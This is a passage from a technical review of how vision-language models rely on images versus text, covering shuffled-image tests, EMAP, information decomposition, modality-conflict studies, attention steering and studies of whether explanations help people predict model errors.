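Gat and colleagues found the reason by following up on the low score. In the original training data, the answer to every yes/no question that began with "can" was no, while 72% of the test answers were yes. CSS's extra examples made the training answers half yes and half no, and the model then answered yes to 94% of these test questions. To test whether this mix alone was enough, the researchers trained an older method, LMH, with the same mix but without editing any image or question. Its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost matching CSS, so the counterfactual images and questions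 had contributed very little.

They found another shortcut in a dataset about social situations in videos, where a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Shuffling the videos lowered accuracy by only about one point. Correct answers tended to sound positive and incorrect ones negative, so a ready-made sentiment classifier that read only the proposed answer was right 66.7% of the time. The dataset's own baseline model, which also received the video and the question, was right 64.8% of the time.

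Gat and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to rely less on images. The three models they tested on VQA-CP fit this pattern, but the four on VQAv2 don't. On VQAv2, the raw image score rose with accuracy, and the score divided by accuracy was between 45.5% and 48.6% for all four models.

### Missing images and wrong images

A shuffled image removes the right evidence and adds wrong evidence at the same time. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *EngIntervene*, separated these effects on a benchmark of 3,229 engineering questions. They tested five models with the right images, with no images, and with images from other questions of the same type and engineering field. The table gives the average scores on two of the four tasks:

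| Task | Right images | No images | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising parts and their functions (multiple choice) | 57.64% | 37.70% | 33.95% |
| Explaining how parts work together (written answers) | 37.75% | 26.73% | 10.67% |

On the written task, the models scored 11 points lower without images and a further 16 points lower with mismatched images. Zhang and colleagues explain that the models described components from the wrong image, which counted as critical errors under the scoring rules. On the multiple-choice task, mismatched images lowered scores only slightly more than missing images did. The extra 16-point drop on the written task therefore partly reflects how the benchmark penalises false statements.

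The choice of test can change which model seems to rely more on images. Across all four tasks, removing the images lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by 13.3 points and Gemma 4-31B's by 9.5, which suggests that Qwen relied on them more. With mismatched images, the total losses were 20.2 points for Qwen and 29.5 for Gemma, which suggests the opposite. Removal measures what the right image adds to the text, while a mismatch also measures how readily the model follows an image that conflicts with the question.

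The effect of removing images also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Gemma's accuracy at recognising parts fell by 19.6 points without images, but its score for judging proposed design changes fell only from 51.32% to 51.27%. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the second result to the text, which stated the design goals and constraints, so the models could earn partial credit.

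### EMAP and accuracy without interactions

Neither test shows whether a model combines the two modalities. A model that scored the image and the text separately and added the results would also lose accuracy when given the wrong image. Hessel and Lee (2020) introduced EMAP in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* to measure how accurate a model would be without any interaction between image and text.

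EMAP runs the model on every text paired with every image in the dataset and puts the scores in a table, with one row per text and one column per image. It then replaces each score:

new score = row mean + column mean − grand mean

The grand mean is the average of the whole table. One equation in the paper adds the grand mean, but the algorithm correctly subtracts it. Hessel and Lee prove that, of all tables in which each score is a text part plus an image part, the resulting table has the smallest squared difference from the original.

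Suppose a model gives these scores for "pneumonia":

| | Hazy X-ray | Clear X-ray | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mention a cough | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Notes mention no cough | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Column mean** | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The new score for the hazy X-ray and the cough is 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3, the same as before. None of the other scores change either, because the haze always adds 2 and the cough always adds 1.

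Now suppose a model gives these scores for "no" in the parking example:

| | Sign bans Sunday parking | Sign bans Monday parking | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Sunday" | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "It is Monday" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Column mean** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every new score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the model can no longer identify when parking is banned, because its answers depended entirely on whether the days matched. EMAP keeps this additive part and discards the interaction, whereas DIME, the method described earlier for single decisions, subtracts the additive part to isolate the interaction.

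Hessel and Lee then compare the accuracy of the new scores with that of the originals, using only the real image-text pairs. On artificial data that required an interaction, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on questions about everyday photos and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, a set of questions that require reasoning about pictures. Both reduced accuracies were still higher than the 23.4% and 18.1% from always giving the most common answer, so the image and text were also useful separately.

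By contrast, on seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the purpose of an Instagram post, removing the interaction in many cases made little or no difference to accuracy. This was true even when the model had beaten a simpler one that couldn't use interactions. A more complex model's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that it combines images and text.

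A model's accuracy can stay the same under EMAP even if the model relies on interactions between image and text. Suppose a model scores "pneumonia" at 3 when the X-ray is hazy and the notes mention a cough, and at −3 for the other three combinations. EMAP changes the score to 1.5 when both signs are present, −1.5 when only one is, and −4.5 when neither is. If a positive score means "pneumonia", every answer stays the same, although the original model required both pieces of evidence. This shows only that adding separate image and text scores is enough to give the same answers. Accuracy can also stay the same because EMAP corrects as many answers as it makes wrong.

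The number of image-text pairs grows with the square of the dataset's size, so 500 examples produce 250,000 pairs. Hessel and Lee suggest using repeated random samples of about 500 examples for large datasets. Many of the pairs will also be unlike anything in the data, such as a question about a dog's colour with a photo of an empty street.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) measures redundancy and synergy separately, so they can't cancel out as they can in an interaction score. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

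PID divides the information about the answer into the redundancy (R) and synergy (S) described earlier, image-unique information (U₁), which only the image carries, and text-unique information (U₂), which only the text carries. None of the four can be negative. With X₁ for the image, X₂ for the text and Y for the answer, they satisfy these equations:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

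I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R − S

In the first example (first column below), the image and the text each contain a copy of the same random bit, which is the answer. In the second, they contain independent random bits, and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1.

| Bits of information | Copied bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| From the image alone | 1 | 0 |
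| From the text alone | 1 | 0 |
| From both | 1 | 1 |
| **Redundancy** | 1 | 0 |
| **Image-unique** | 0 | 0 |
| **Text-unique** | 0 | 0 |
| **Synergy** | 0 | 1 |

The equations are enough to solve these two cases, but usually they aren't, because the last equation follows from the other three, which leaves three measurements for four unknowns. Suppose the answer consists of two bits. The image could supply one and the text the other, giving one bit of unique information from each. Or the image and text could both contain the first bit, and the second could be the exclusive-or of another bit from each, giving one bit of redundancy and one of synergy. Either way, each modality alone provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2.

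Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, settle this with a definition that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It considers every imaginary dataset Q in which the image has the same statistical relationship with the answer as in the real data, and so does the text, but the way images and texts go together can differ. The smallest total information in any of these datasets is what the two can provide without synergy:

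S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

In the exclusive-or case, neither bit alone is related to the answer, so all three can be independent under Q. The minimum is then 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

### Information use in 26 models

Real images and texts are far too complex for an exact calculation, so Xiu and colleagues estimate the four parts:

1. They average the vectors of all the image tokens to get X₁ and those of all the text tokens to get X₂.
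2. They run the model on both inputs, then replace the text's vectors with random noise, and then do the same for the image's. The noise has the same average and spread as the vectors it replaces.
3. They record the probabilities of the answer options in each run. If the options together score below 0.3, they treat all of them as equally likely, so that a model's weak guesses don't look like confident answers.
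4. They train a small neural network on three quarters of the examples to find the dataset Q that minimises the total information, then calculate the four parts on the rest.

Y is the model's own answer, right or wrong, so the method doesn't need the correct answers. It measures where the information behind the model's behaviour comes from, not whether that information is valid evidence.

Xiu and colleagues applied this to 26 open models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice datasets. Redundancy and image-unique information were small throughout. Synergy was high on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in a photo. It was lower on Reefknot, which asks about relations between objects, and on the medical dataset PMC-VQA, where text-unique information was higher. The researchers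 call the first pattern "synergy-driven" and the second "knowledge-driven".

They then ranked the 26 models on each measure and calculated the correlations between the rankings:

| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and loss without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
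| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The last column uses the drop in accuracy when the researchers removed the image. On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were clearly more accurate and lost more accuracy without images. The evidence for a separate "knowledge-driven" regime is weaker. Text-unique information never correlated more strongly with accuracy than synergy did, and on Reefknot both correlations with accuracy could be due to chance.

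The scoring may account for some of the correlation between synergy and accuracy. Xiu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its first token is the right option letter. A model that writes full sentences instead would get low accuracy, and if it also gave the option letters little probability, the 0.3 threshold would remove most of its measured information. The accuracy lost without images is not fully independent confirmation either, because a more accurate model can lose more accuracy.

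Model families tended to keep the same profile across datasets. InternVL and Qwen models had more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more text-unique information. But a model with no measured synergy can still use the image. On one question about a map, Gemma 3 favoured "Vermont" when given only the text. With the map, it correctly answered "Massachusetts", yet its estimated synergy was zero.

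Xiu and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. The four parts depend on how the model reacts to noise, which isn't the same as having no image or no text. In their robustness checks, changing the averaging method and the 0.3 threshold made almost no difference, but they didn't vary the noise. The method needs a fixed set of answer options, so it doesn't cover freely written answers. The correlations also don't show that increasing a model's synergy would make it more accurate.

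### Where the information appears inside a model

Xiu and colleagues also estimated the four parts after each layer by applying the model's final output step to the intermediate results. This gave no meaningful predictions for two of the six models. In the others, synergy generally appeared in the middle to late layers and rose sharply at the last one. In the two versions of LLaVA-1.5 that they retrained, synergy stayed low during training to connect image vectors to the language model, and grew once training on visual questions and instructions began.

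Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, seem to have found the opposite. In two LLaVA models answering six kinds of GQA questions, text-unique information made up about 82% of the total at the last layer, image-unique information about 6%, and synergy less than 2%.

The two studies define the modalities differently. Xiu and colleagues compare the image and text that enter the model. Wu and colleagues compare the vectors at the image's positions with those at the question's positions inside each layer. By the late layers, the question's vectors have taken in information from the image, which this method can count as text-unique. The 82% therefore doesn't mean that the question alone determined most of the answer. Wu and colleagues themselves conclude that the models translate visual evidence into the language part of the network.

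They tested this by stopping image information from reaching the question's positions. Image-unique information rose, as they had predicted. Synergy also rose, which they interpret as a less efficient way to compensate for the blocked route. More synergy therefore doesn't always mean that a model works better.

In *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied PID to video and sound while keeping the written question fixed. They tested three models on questions about music videos. Even on questions designed to require both sight and sound, most of the information came from one of them alone, usually the video. Shuffling the videos and the soundtracks separately supported this result.

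Fang and colleagues also ran the image-text version on 20 models and six datasets, and broadly confirmed Xiu and colleagues' patterns. Both studies used the same estimator and similar noise, so their agreement doesn't rule out a bias from either. For the video and sound analysis, Fang and colleagues replaced the sudden 0.3 cut-off with a gradual one. If the options together score 0.29, the sudden cut-off discards the model's prediction, while the gradual one keeps about 97% of it and mixes in 3% of an even guess.

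### Text and images in medical questions

Medical questions often come with a detailed description of the patient, which may be enough to answer them. *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* reports that the two chatbots answered 70% of image-based exam questions for medical students correctly. Removing the patient description significantly lowered their accuracy, while removing the image made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the descriptions mattered, but weaker evidence that the images didn't. The images may have had a benefit too small to reach significance, or they may have helped on some questions and led to wrong answers on others.

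Buckley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions* (Nature Communications, 2026). As the text became more informative, the models relied on it more than on the image.

Hasić and colleagues compared their own results with this finding. For their 47 dermatology cases, the table adds the group with medium-length descriptions to the averages given earlier:

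| Description | Cases | Image | Text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 41.8% | 29.8% | 28.4% |
| Medium | 16 | 24.8% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| Long | 15 | 16.1% | 52.7% | 31.2% |

Individual cases varied widely around the trend towards text (correlation = 0.36), but the trend was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012).

The groups contain different patients, so the table doesn't show what would happen if a doctor wrote a longer description of the same patient. Doctors may write more about conditions that are hard to recognise from a photo, and relying more on the text would make sense for those conditions. A longer description also has more sentences that the search for counterfactual edits can change, which might by itself raise the text share. Shortening each description in steps while keeping the photo and the answer options fixed would separate the effect of the text from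 differences between patients.

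## Giving a model images and text that disagree

When an image and a text support the same answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. A conflict test uses a counterfactual edit, changing one modality and keeping the other fixed, so that the two support different answers. For example, a researcher could keep an X-ray that shows a hazy patch and change the notes from "hazy patch in the left lung" to "both lungs clear". The model followed the X-ray if it still answers "pneumonia", and the notes if it switches to "no pneumonia".

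Something other than the modality can decide the result, so a fair test needs four controls:

- **Equal content.** Both sources should give equally direct evidence. The sentence "The sky is grey" states an answer that a photo only shows.
- **Equal difficulty.** The model should be about as good at answering from either source alone. A blurred photo might lose to a clear sentence only because of the blur.
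- **Order.** Each pair should appear in both orders, with the instructions in the same place.
- **Existing beliefs.** One of the two answers may match what the model learned in training. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that models tend to accept new information about something named in text but fall back on what they learned in training when it appears in an image.

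### "Blind faith in text"

An influential early test came from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*. They gave ten models 5,500 questions about everyday photos, documents, maths problems and web pages, each with accurate, false or unrelated text. A sentence before the text warned that it might be wrong. They looked only at cases where a model's answer from the image alone differed from its answer from the text alone, and calculated:

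text preference ratio = answers matching the text / (answers matching the text + answers matching the image)

The table gives results for six of the models on everyday photos with false text:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with false text | Text preference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7% | 35.2% | 74.1% |
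| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues described the pattern as "blind faith in text". That fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B much better than Claude Sonnet, which followed the image about nine times out of ten. False text can lower accuracy even when the ratio is low, because the ratio leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio was only 29.2%, but its accuracy fell by 35 points.

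The preference also depended on the task. GPT-4o's ratio was 27% for everyday photos, 49% for maths problems and under 1% for identifying the brand behind a web page. Models tended to follow the image when they were confident about it and unsure about the text, and to follow the text when the opposite was true, so even in this study their reliance on text was not entirely blind. For most questions, GPT-4o had written the false text so that a reader could answer without the image, which made the text very direct evidence.

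The study found that Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the image. However, the task instructions and the warning moved with the text, so the comparison changed two things at once. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions first and the question last, and swapped only the image and its description. Across three vision models and two sets of photos, the models followed the image 12 to 28 points more often when it came last. With unrelated text, the same swap changed the results by less than 3 points.

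They also repeated the original layout with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Moving the image last lowered the share of answers that matched the image from 42.6% to 28.9%. With their own layout, on questions the model could answer from either source alone, the same move raised the share from 14.9% to 32.6%. The two layouts also differ in the warning and the answer format. A closer comparison kept the original wording and fixed only its position. This changed the effect of moving the image last from −28.6 points to +9.5, but the comparison used only about 20 examples.

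The order of the image and text doesn't fully explain the preference for text. On one set of photos, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 91.5% of questions correctly from the photo alone. When the photo was paired with a conflicting description, the model followed the photo only 45% of the time, even though the photo came last and the prompt included an instruction to answer from it.

### The same passage as text and as an image

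Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) kept the content equal in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* by giving models the same passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of that text. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions. ConflictQA uses separate passages that language models wrote to support different answers. NQ-Swap uses real passages in which another name or term replaces the original answer.

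Lee and colleagues first checked what each model already believed. They asked every question five times without a passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer each time. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer. A model counted as following the passage only if all three of its replies matched the passage's answer. The normalized image-over-text gap compares the two rates:

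gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

A gap of 100 means that the model followed only images, and −100 means that it followed only text. On ConflictQA, the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply that it followed 53.3% of the passages when they were images and 21.3% when they were text:

gap = 100 × (53.3 − 21.3) / (53.3 + 21.3) = 42.9

Changing only the form of the passage more than doubled the rate at which Claude followed it, the largest gap in the experiment. Nine of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset, but many were small, such as 0.5 for InternVL3-38B on ConflictQA. Both LLaVA models followed text more often on both datasets.

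Poor reading doesn't seem to explain these differences. Lee and colleagues asked three models to transcribe the pictures, and all three did so almost perfectly, including a LLaVA model that favoured text. But how software prepares an image for the model can matter a lot. When the researchers resized and divided images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B as LLaVA does, Qwen's gap on NQ-Swap went from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Preparing LLaVA's images as Qwen does changed LLaVA's gap only to −30.9.

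In a second experiment, each model received two passages at once, one as text and one as an image. They supported different answers, and neither matched what the model already believed. The researchers also swapped which passage appeared in which form, so that a more convincing passage would not always favour the same modality. These are the results for InternVL3-38B on ConflictQA:

| | Image first | Image last |
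|---|---|---|
| Followed the image | 28.1% | 78.7% |
| Followed the text | 43.3% | 6.4% |
| Gap | −21.3 | 84.9 |

The gap changed sign when the order was reversed for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 of 13 on NQ-Swap. Most of these models favoured whichever passage came last, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the image in both orders, and the LLaVA models favoured the text in both. A sign change can be tiny, though, as with OmniVinci, whose gap on NQ-Swap went from 0.9 to −0.8.

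The normalized gap can also be similar for models that behave very differently. With the image last, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 84.6 on ConflictQA, almost the same as InternVL3-38B. But Claude followed the image only 30.1% of the time and the text 2.5% of the time. In the remaining two thirds of cases, it followed neither passage consistently.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding of text preference, because a picture of a passage states the answer in words, while a photo of a natural scene may require the model to recognise or count objects.

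Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, found that the kind of image can matter. They damaged either the image or the text and measured how far each model's preference shifted toward the undamaged source. When the image showed an arithmetic problem and the text gave a different problem, five of six small models shifted more when the text was damaged. When a chart conflicted with a written report, all six shifted more when the chart was damaged. This reversal remained after adjusting for how much the damage reduced accuracy on each source alone. It also remained when pictures of plain tables replaced the charts, so the bars and axes were not the cause. However, the two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show that the kind of image alone caused the reversal.

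### Uncertainty and inherent preference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, propose that two factors determine whether a model follows the image or the text: how uncertain it is about each in that case, and an inherent preference that remains when it is equally uncertain about both.

They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's answer:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

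Here p(y) is the probability of each possible next token y. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and higher when it spreads probability over several tokens. Running the model with only the text and the question gives H for the text, and running it with only the image and the question gives H for the image. The next formula compares them:

relative uncertainty = 2 × (H for text − H for image) / (H for text + H for image)

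If H is 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, the relative uncertainty is −1. A negative value means the model is more certain about the text.

The researchers created conflicts of widely varying difficulty using questions about the colours of shapes. The easiest images contained one large shape, and the hardest hid a small one among 70 others. The easiest texts stated a colour directly, as in "The square is blue". A harder one said that the square was the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings. The analysis covered six models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. For each model, it used only cases that the model answered correctly both from the image alone and from the text alone.

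For all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as the text's relative uncertainty rose. Zhang and colleagues measure a model's inherent preference by its balance point, the relative uncertainty at which this probability is 50%. A model with a balance point of −0.5 prefers images, because the text has to be easier than the image for the model to follow both equally often. It would still usually follow the text in the example above, because the relative uncertainty there is −1, which is below −0.5.

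The Qwen models had negative balance points, while those of the LLaVA models were near or above zero. Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger preference for images than Qwen2-VL, according to their balance points. Qwen2-VL still followed images more often overall, because more of the images in this dataset were easy for it relative to the text.

The steady decline is good evidence that difficulty affects the choice. The evidence for an inherent preference is weaker, because the balance points varied considerably between datasets and moved closer to zero when the model was less certain overall. The balance point therefore describes a model's behavior on a particular kind of data rather than a fixed trait.

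Zhang and colleagues also tracked which answer scored higher at each layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the higher-scoring answer switched between the image's and the text's an average of 1.43 times in cases near the balance point and 0.71 times in others. They see this switching as the mechanism behind the model's hesitation. But when two answers have similar scores, even small changes between layers can reverse their order, so the switching may be a result of the close scores and not the cause of the hesitation.

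Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it. Their formula predicts the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer:

log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

The prior is the log-odds when the model has only the question. The evidence from a source is how much adding only that source shifts the log-odds from the prior, with negative values favoring the image's answer.

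The researchers blurred images and replaced words in the texts to vary the evidence. They fitted the two weights to examples with at most one damaged source, then predicted the results on new examples with both damaged. The formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in four small models. A rule that followed the more confident source accounted for 45% to 61%, so the models seem to blend the two sources. Adding an interaction between the image and text evidence made almost no difference.

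This separation explains how a model can give images more weight and still follow the text. On questions about real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text 0.675 times as much weight as images, but the text evidence was 2.88 times as strong. The text therefore contributed 1.94 times as much as the image (0.675 × 2.88), and the model leaned toward the text. On questions about documents, the model gave text 0.66 times as much weight, and the text evidence was only 1.44 times as strong. The text therefore contributed 0.95 times as much as the image, and the model leaned toward the image. Much of the "blind faith in text" could likewise have come from texts that stated their answers clearly.

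### Steering a model toward one source

Sometimes it is clear in advance which source a model should trust, but instructions don't reliably enforce this. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered Deng and colleagues' text preference ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to consider both sources, its answers became less balanced, with its gap rising from 1.8 to 71.3 when the image came first.

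Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, instead change the calculations inside the model's attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel within each layer. They run the model on a conflicting pair, on the image alone and on the text alone. They then copy one head's output from the image-only run into the conflict run and measure how far this moves the model toward the answer the image supports. They repeat this with the text-only run, measuring movement toward the text's answer. Heads with the strongest effects in both directions score highest. Using ten examples, the researchers chose 30 heads from more than a thousand.

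To steer the model toward the image, they raise these heads' attention scores for image tokens and lower them for text tokens. To steer it toward the text, they do the opposite. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B gave each answer on 2,000 photos with conflicting descriptions:

| | Image's answer | Text's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Told to answer from the image | 61.1% | 28.5% |
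| Steered toward the image | 79.5% | 5.3% |
| Told to answer from the text | 24.9% | 64.6% |
| Steered toward the text | 1.3% | 86.8% |

Steering the same heads also worked on three other sets of conflicts. Steering toward the image was less effective in some other models. InternVL3-8B, for example, gave the image's answer in only 51.7% of cases on the photos in the table.

Successful steering shows that changing the attention of these heads is enough to redirect the answer. The choice of heads matters too, because steering 30 random heads toward the image had almost no effect. But successful steering doesn't show that these heads caused the original preference. Pan and colleagues raise the attention scores for one source by as much as 30 and lower those for the other by the same amount. Attention depends on the exponential of these scores, so at the highest-scoring head this multiplies the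 ratio of attention between the sources by about e⁶⁰, which effectively hides one of them. Covering up the text would also make a model follow the image, but it wouldn't explain why the model had followed the text before.

Copying the heads' outputs gives better evidence about the cause because it shows that those outputs affect the choice. The preference could still originate before the information reaches these heads, for example in how strongly the model encodes each source. One could investigate this by testing whether the heads' normal attention predicts which source the model follows in individual cases, and whether equalizing that attention removes the preference.

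Deleting the less trusted source is simpler than steering but loses useful information when the two sources agree. Pan and colleagues therefore also tested a version of steering that compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers more strongly when they differ. On its calibration examples, this comparison correctly identified 83% of conflicting pairs and 74% of agreeing ones. It requires two extra model runs per question.

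### Why preference under conflict is not weight under agreement

A conflict test records which source had more influence on the model's answer, but not how much more. Suppose the text always adds 2.1 to the score of the answer it supports, and the image always adds 1.9. When they conflict, the model follows the text every time, so its text preference ratio is 100%. If both support the same answer and their contributions still add, the image provides 1.9 of the total of 4.0, or almost half.

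The contributions may also change when the sources agree, for example if their evidence is redundant. Barua and colleagues' weights don't show whether this happens, because the researchers fitted and tested them only on cases where the sources conflict.

Pan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how misleading a conflict can be:

| Input | Gave the image's answer |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 85.4% |
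| Image with agreeing text | 94.5% |
| Image with conflicting text | 47.3% |
| Heavily blurred image alone | 65.1% |
| Heavily blurred image with conflicting text | 3.2% |

The model could still answer most questions from the blurred image, even though the conflict alone would make the image seem almost useless. The text also looks much more influential when it is contradicted than when it is removed, because conflicting text, like a shuffled image, adds wrong evidence. Replacing the agreeing text with conflicting text lowers the share from 94.5% to 47.3%, while removing it lowers the share only to 85.4%.

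The four-score calculation with neutral references can measure each source's contribution when the image and text agree. It also works for questions that require synergy, where a conflict test can't be set up in the usual way. In the parking example, neither the sign nor the message "It is Sunday" supports an answer alone, so the two can't support conflicting answers.

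## Whether the explanations help people judge a model

An explanation can describe accurately what a model used and still be no help to the person who reads it. Researchers measure three kinds of help, and each needs its own control group:

| Outcome | What people do | What counts as correct | What the control group sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the model will answer on a changed input | The model's actual answer | The original input, the model's answer and the changed input |
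| Error detection | Say whether the model's answer is right | The true answer | The same input and answer, without the explanation |
| Decision | Give their own answer with the model's help | The true answer | One group sees the model's answer without the explanation, and another works without the model |

A study of whether explanations improve people's decisions needs two control groups, one with no AI and one that sees the model's answer without an explanation. The answer may help by itself, and researchers who compared only against the group with no AI would credit the explanation with that benefit too.

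Measuring error detection also requires more than one score. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts every answer will judge 80% of the answers correctly without detecting any errors. Studies therefore report over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) and under-reliance (rejecting right ones) separately.

The list leaves out trust because more trust is only good if the model is reliable. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a study that paid lay participants a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of each skin-lesion prediction, with no reward for trusting more or less.

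### Predicting what the model will answer

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, ran an early test with 280 crowd workers and a model that answered questions about photos. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photos. Some predicted whether the model would be right, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photos, some workers got feedback after every guess. The table gives accuracy on the last 50, when nobody did:

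| | Will the model be right? | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common outcome for the task or question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

The researchers also tried three kinds of explanation: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, heatmaps over the photo and the words of the question, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. None made a significant difference, with or without feedback. The study could have missed a small benefit, but 50 practice examples clearly helped much more. Practice worked because the model followed simple patterns, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photo showed. Current models follow fewer patterns this crude, so the same amount of practice may teach people less about them.

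In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for written explanations called counterfactual simulatability. People read a model's explanation and infer how the model would answer a related question, and the researchers compare that inference with the model's actual answer. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

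The test has two scores:

precision = correct inferences / related questions to which the explanation implies an answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions

On yes/no questions about facts, precision was 77% to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.012). Noisy ratings don't account for this, since different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388.

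These questions were all text, but the test extends easily to an image with a message. Suppose a model tells the driver "no, because the sign bans parking on Sundays and today is Sunday", but it actually ignores the photo and says "no" whenever the message mentions Sunday:

| Changed input | What a reader expects | What the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign, "It is Monday" | Yes | Yes |
| Sign bans Monday parking, "It is Sunday" | Yes | No |
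| Sign bans Monday parking, "It is Monday" | No | Yes |

Precision is 1/3, but it would have been 100% if the researchers had changed only the message. A photo of a fire hydrant with no sign wouldn't count toward precision, because the explanation implies nothing about hydrants.

A driver who never saw the explanation would probably make the same three predictions from knowing how parking signs work. High precision therefore doesn't show that an explanation helped, and Chen and colleagues had no group that made predictions without one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describe a better, two-phase procedure. The predictor sees everything except the explanation and makes a prediction, then predicts again with the explanation, and the score is the improvement. If the same person does both phases, though, some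 of the improvement may come from having a second try.

The results look worse with a control of this kind. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, in place of human readers. These readers did no better with explanations by two Qwen models than with the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were often wrong. An earlier study of other tasks found a benefit, so the effect may depend on the task.

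In the pilot for *GANterfactual* (2022), a study of a pneumonia classifier, participants often assumed that the AI reasoned as they did. In the main study, 118 people therefore diagnosed each X-ray themselves before predicting the classifier's diagnosis. The study compared counterfactual X-rays with two kinds of heatmap but had no group without explanations, so it could rank the three formats but not show that any of them helped.

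Free-text answers need a looser standard, because nobody can predict a model's exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a news summary. If a model's explanation is that summaries should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening will mention the ceremony.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

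In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave models that answer questions about images a defect that should have been easy to spot, by secretly converting some images to greyscale before the models received them. All 160 participants saw the colour versions. The researchers kept only the greyscale cases that the models got wrong but had answered correctly in colour. Half the participants saw only the models' answers, and half also saw explanations.

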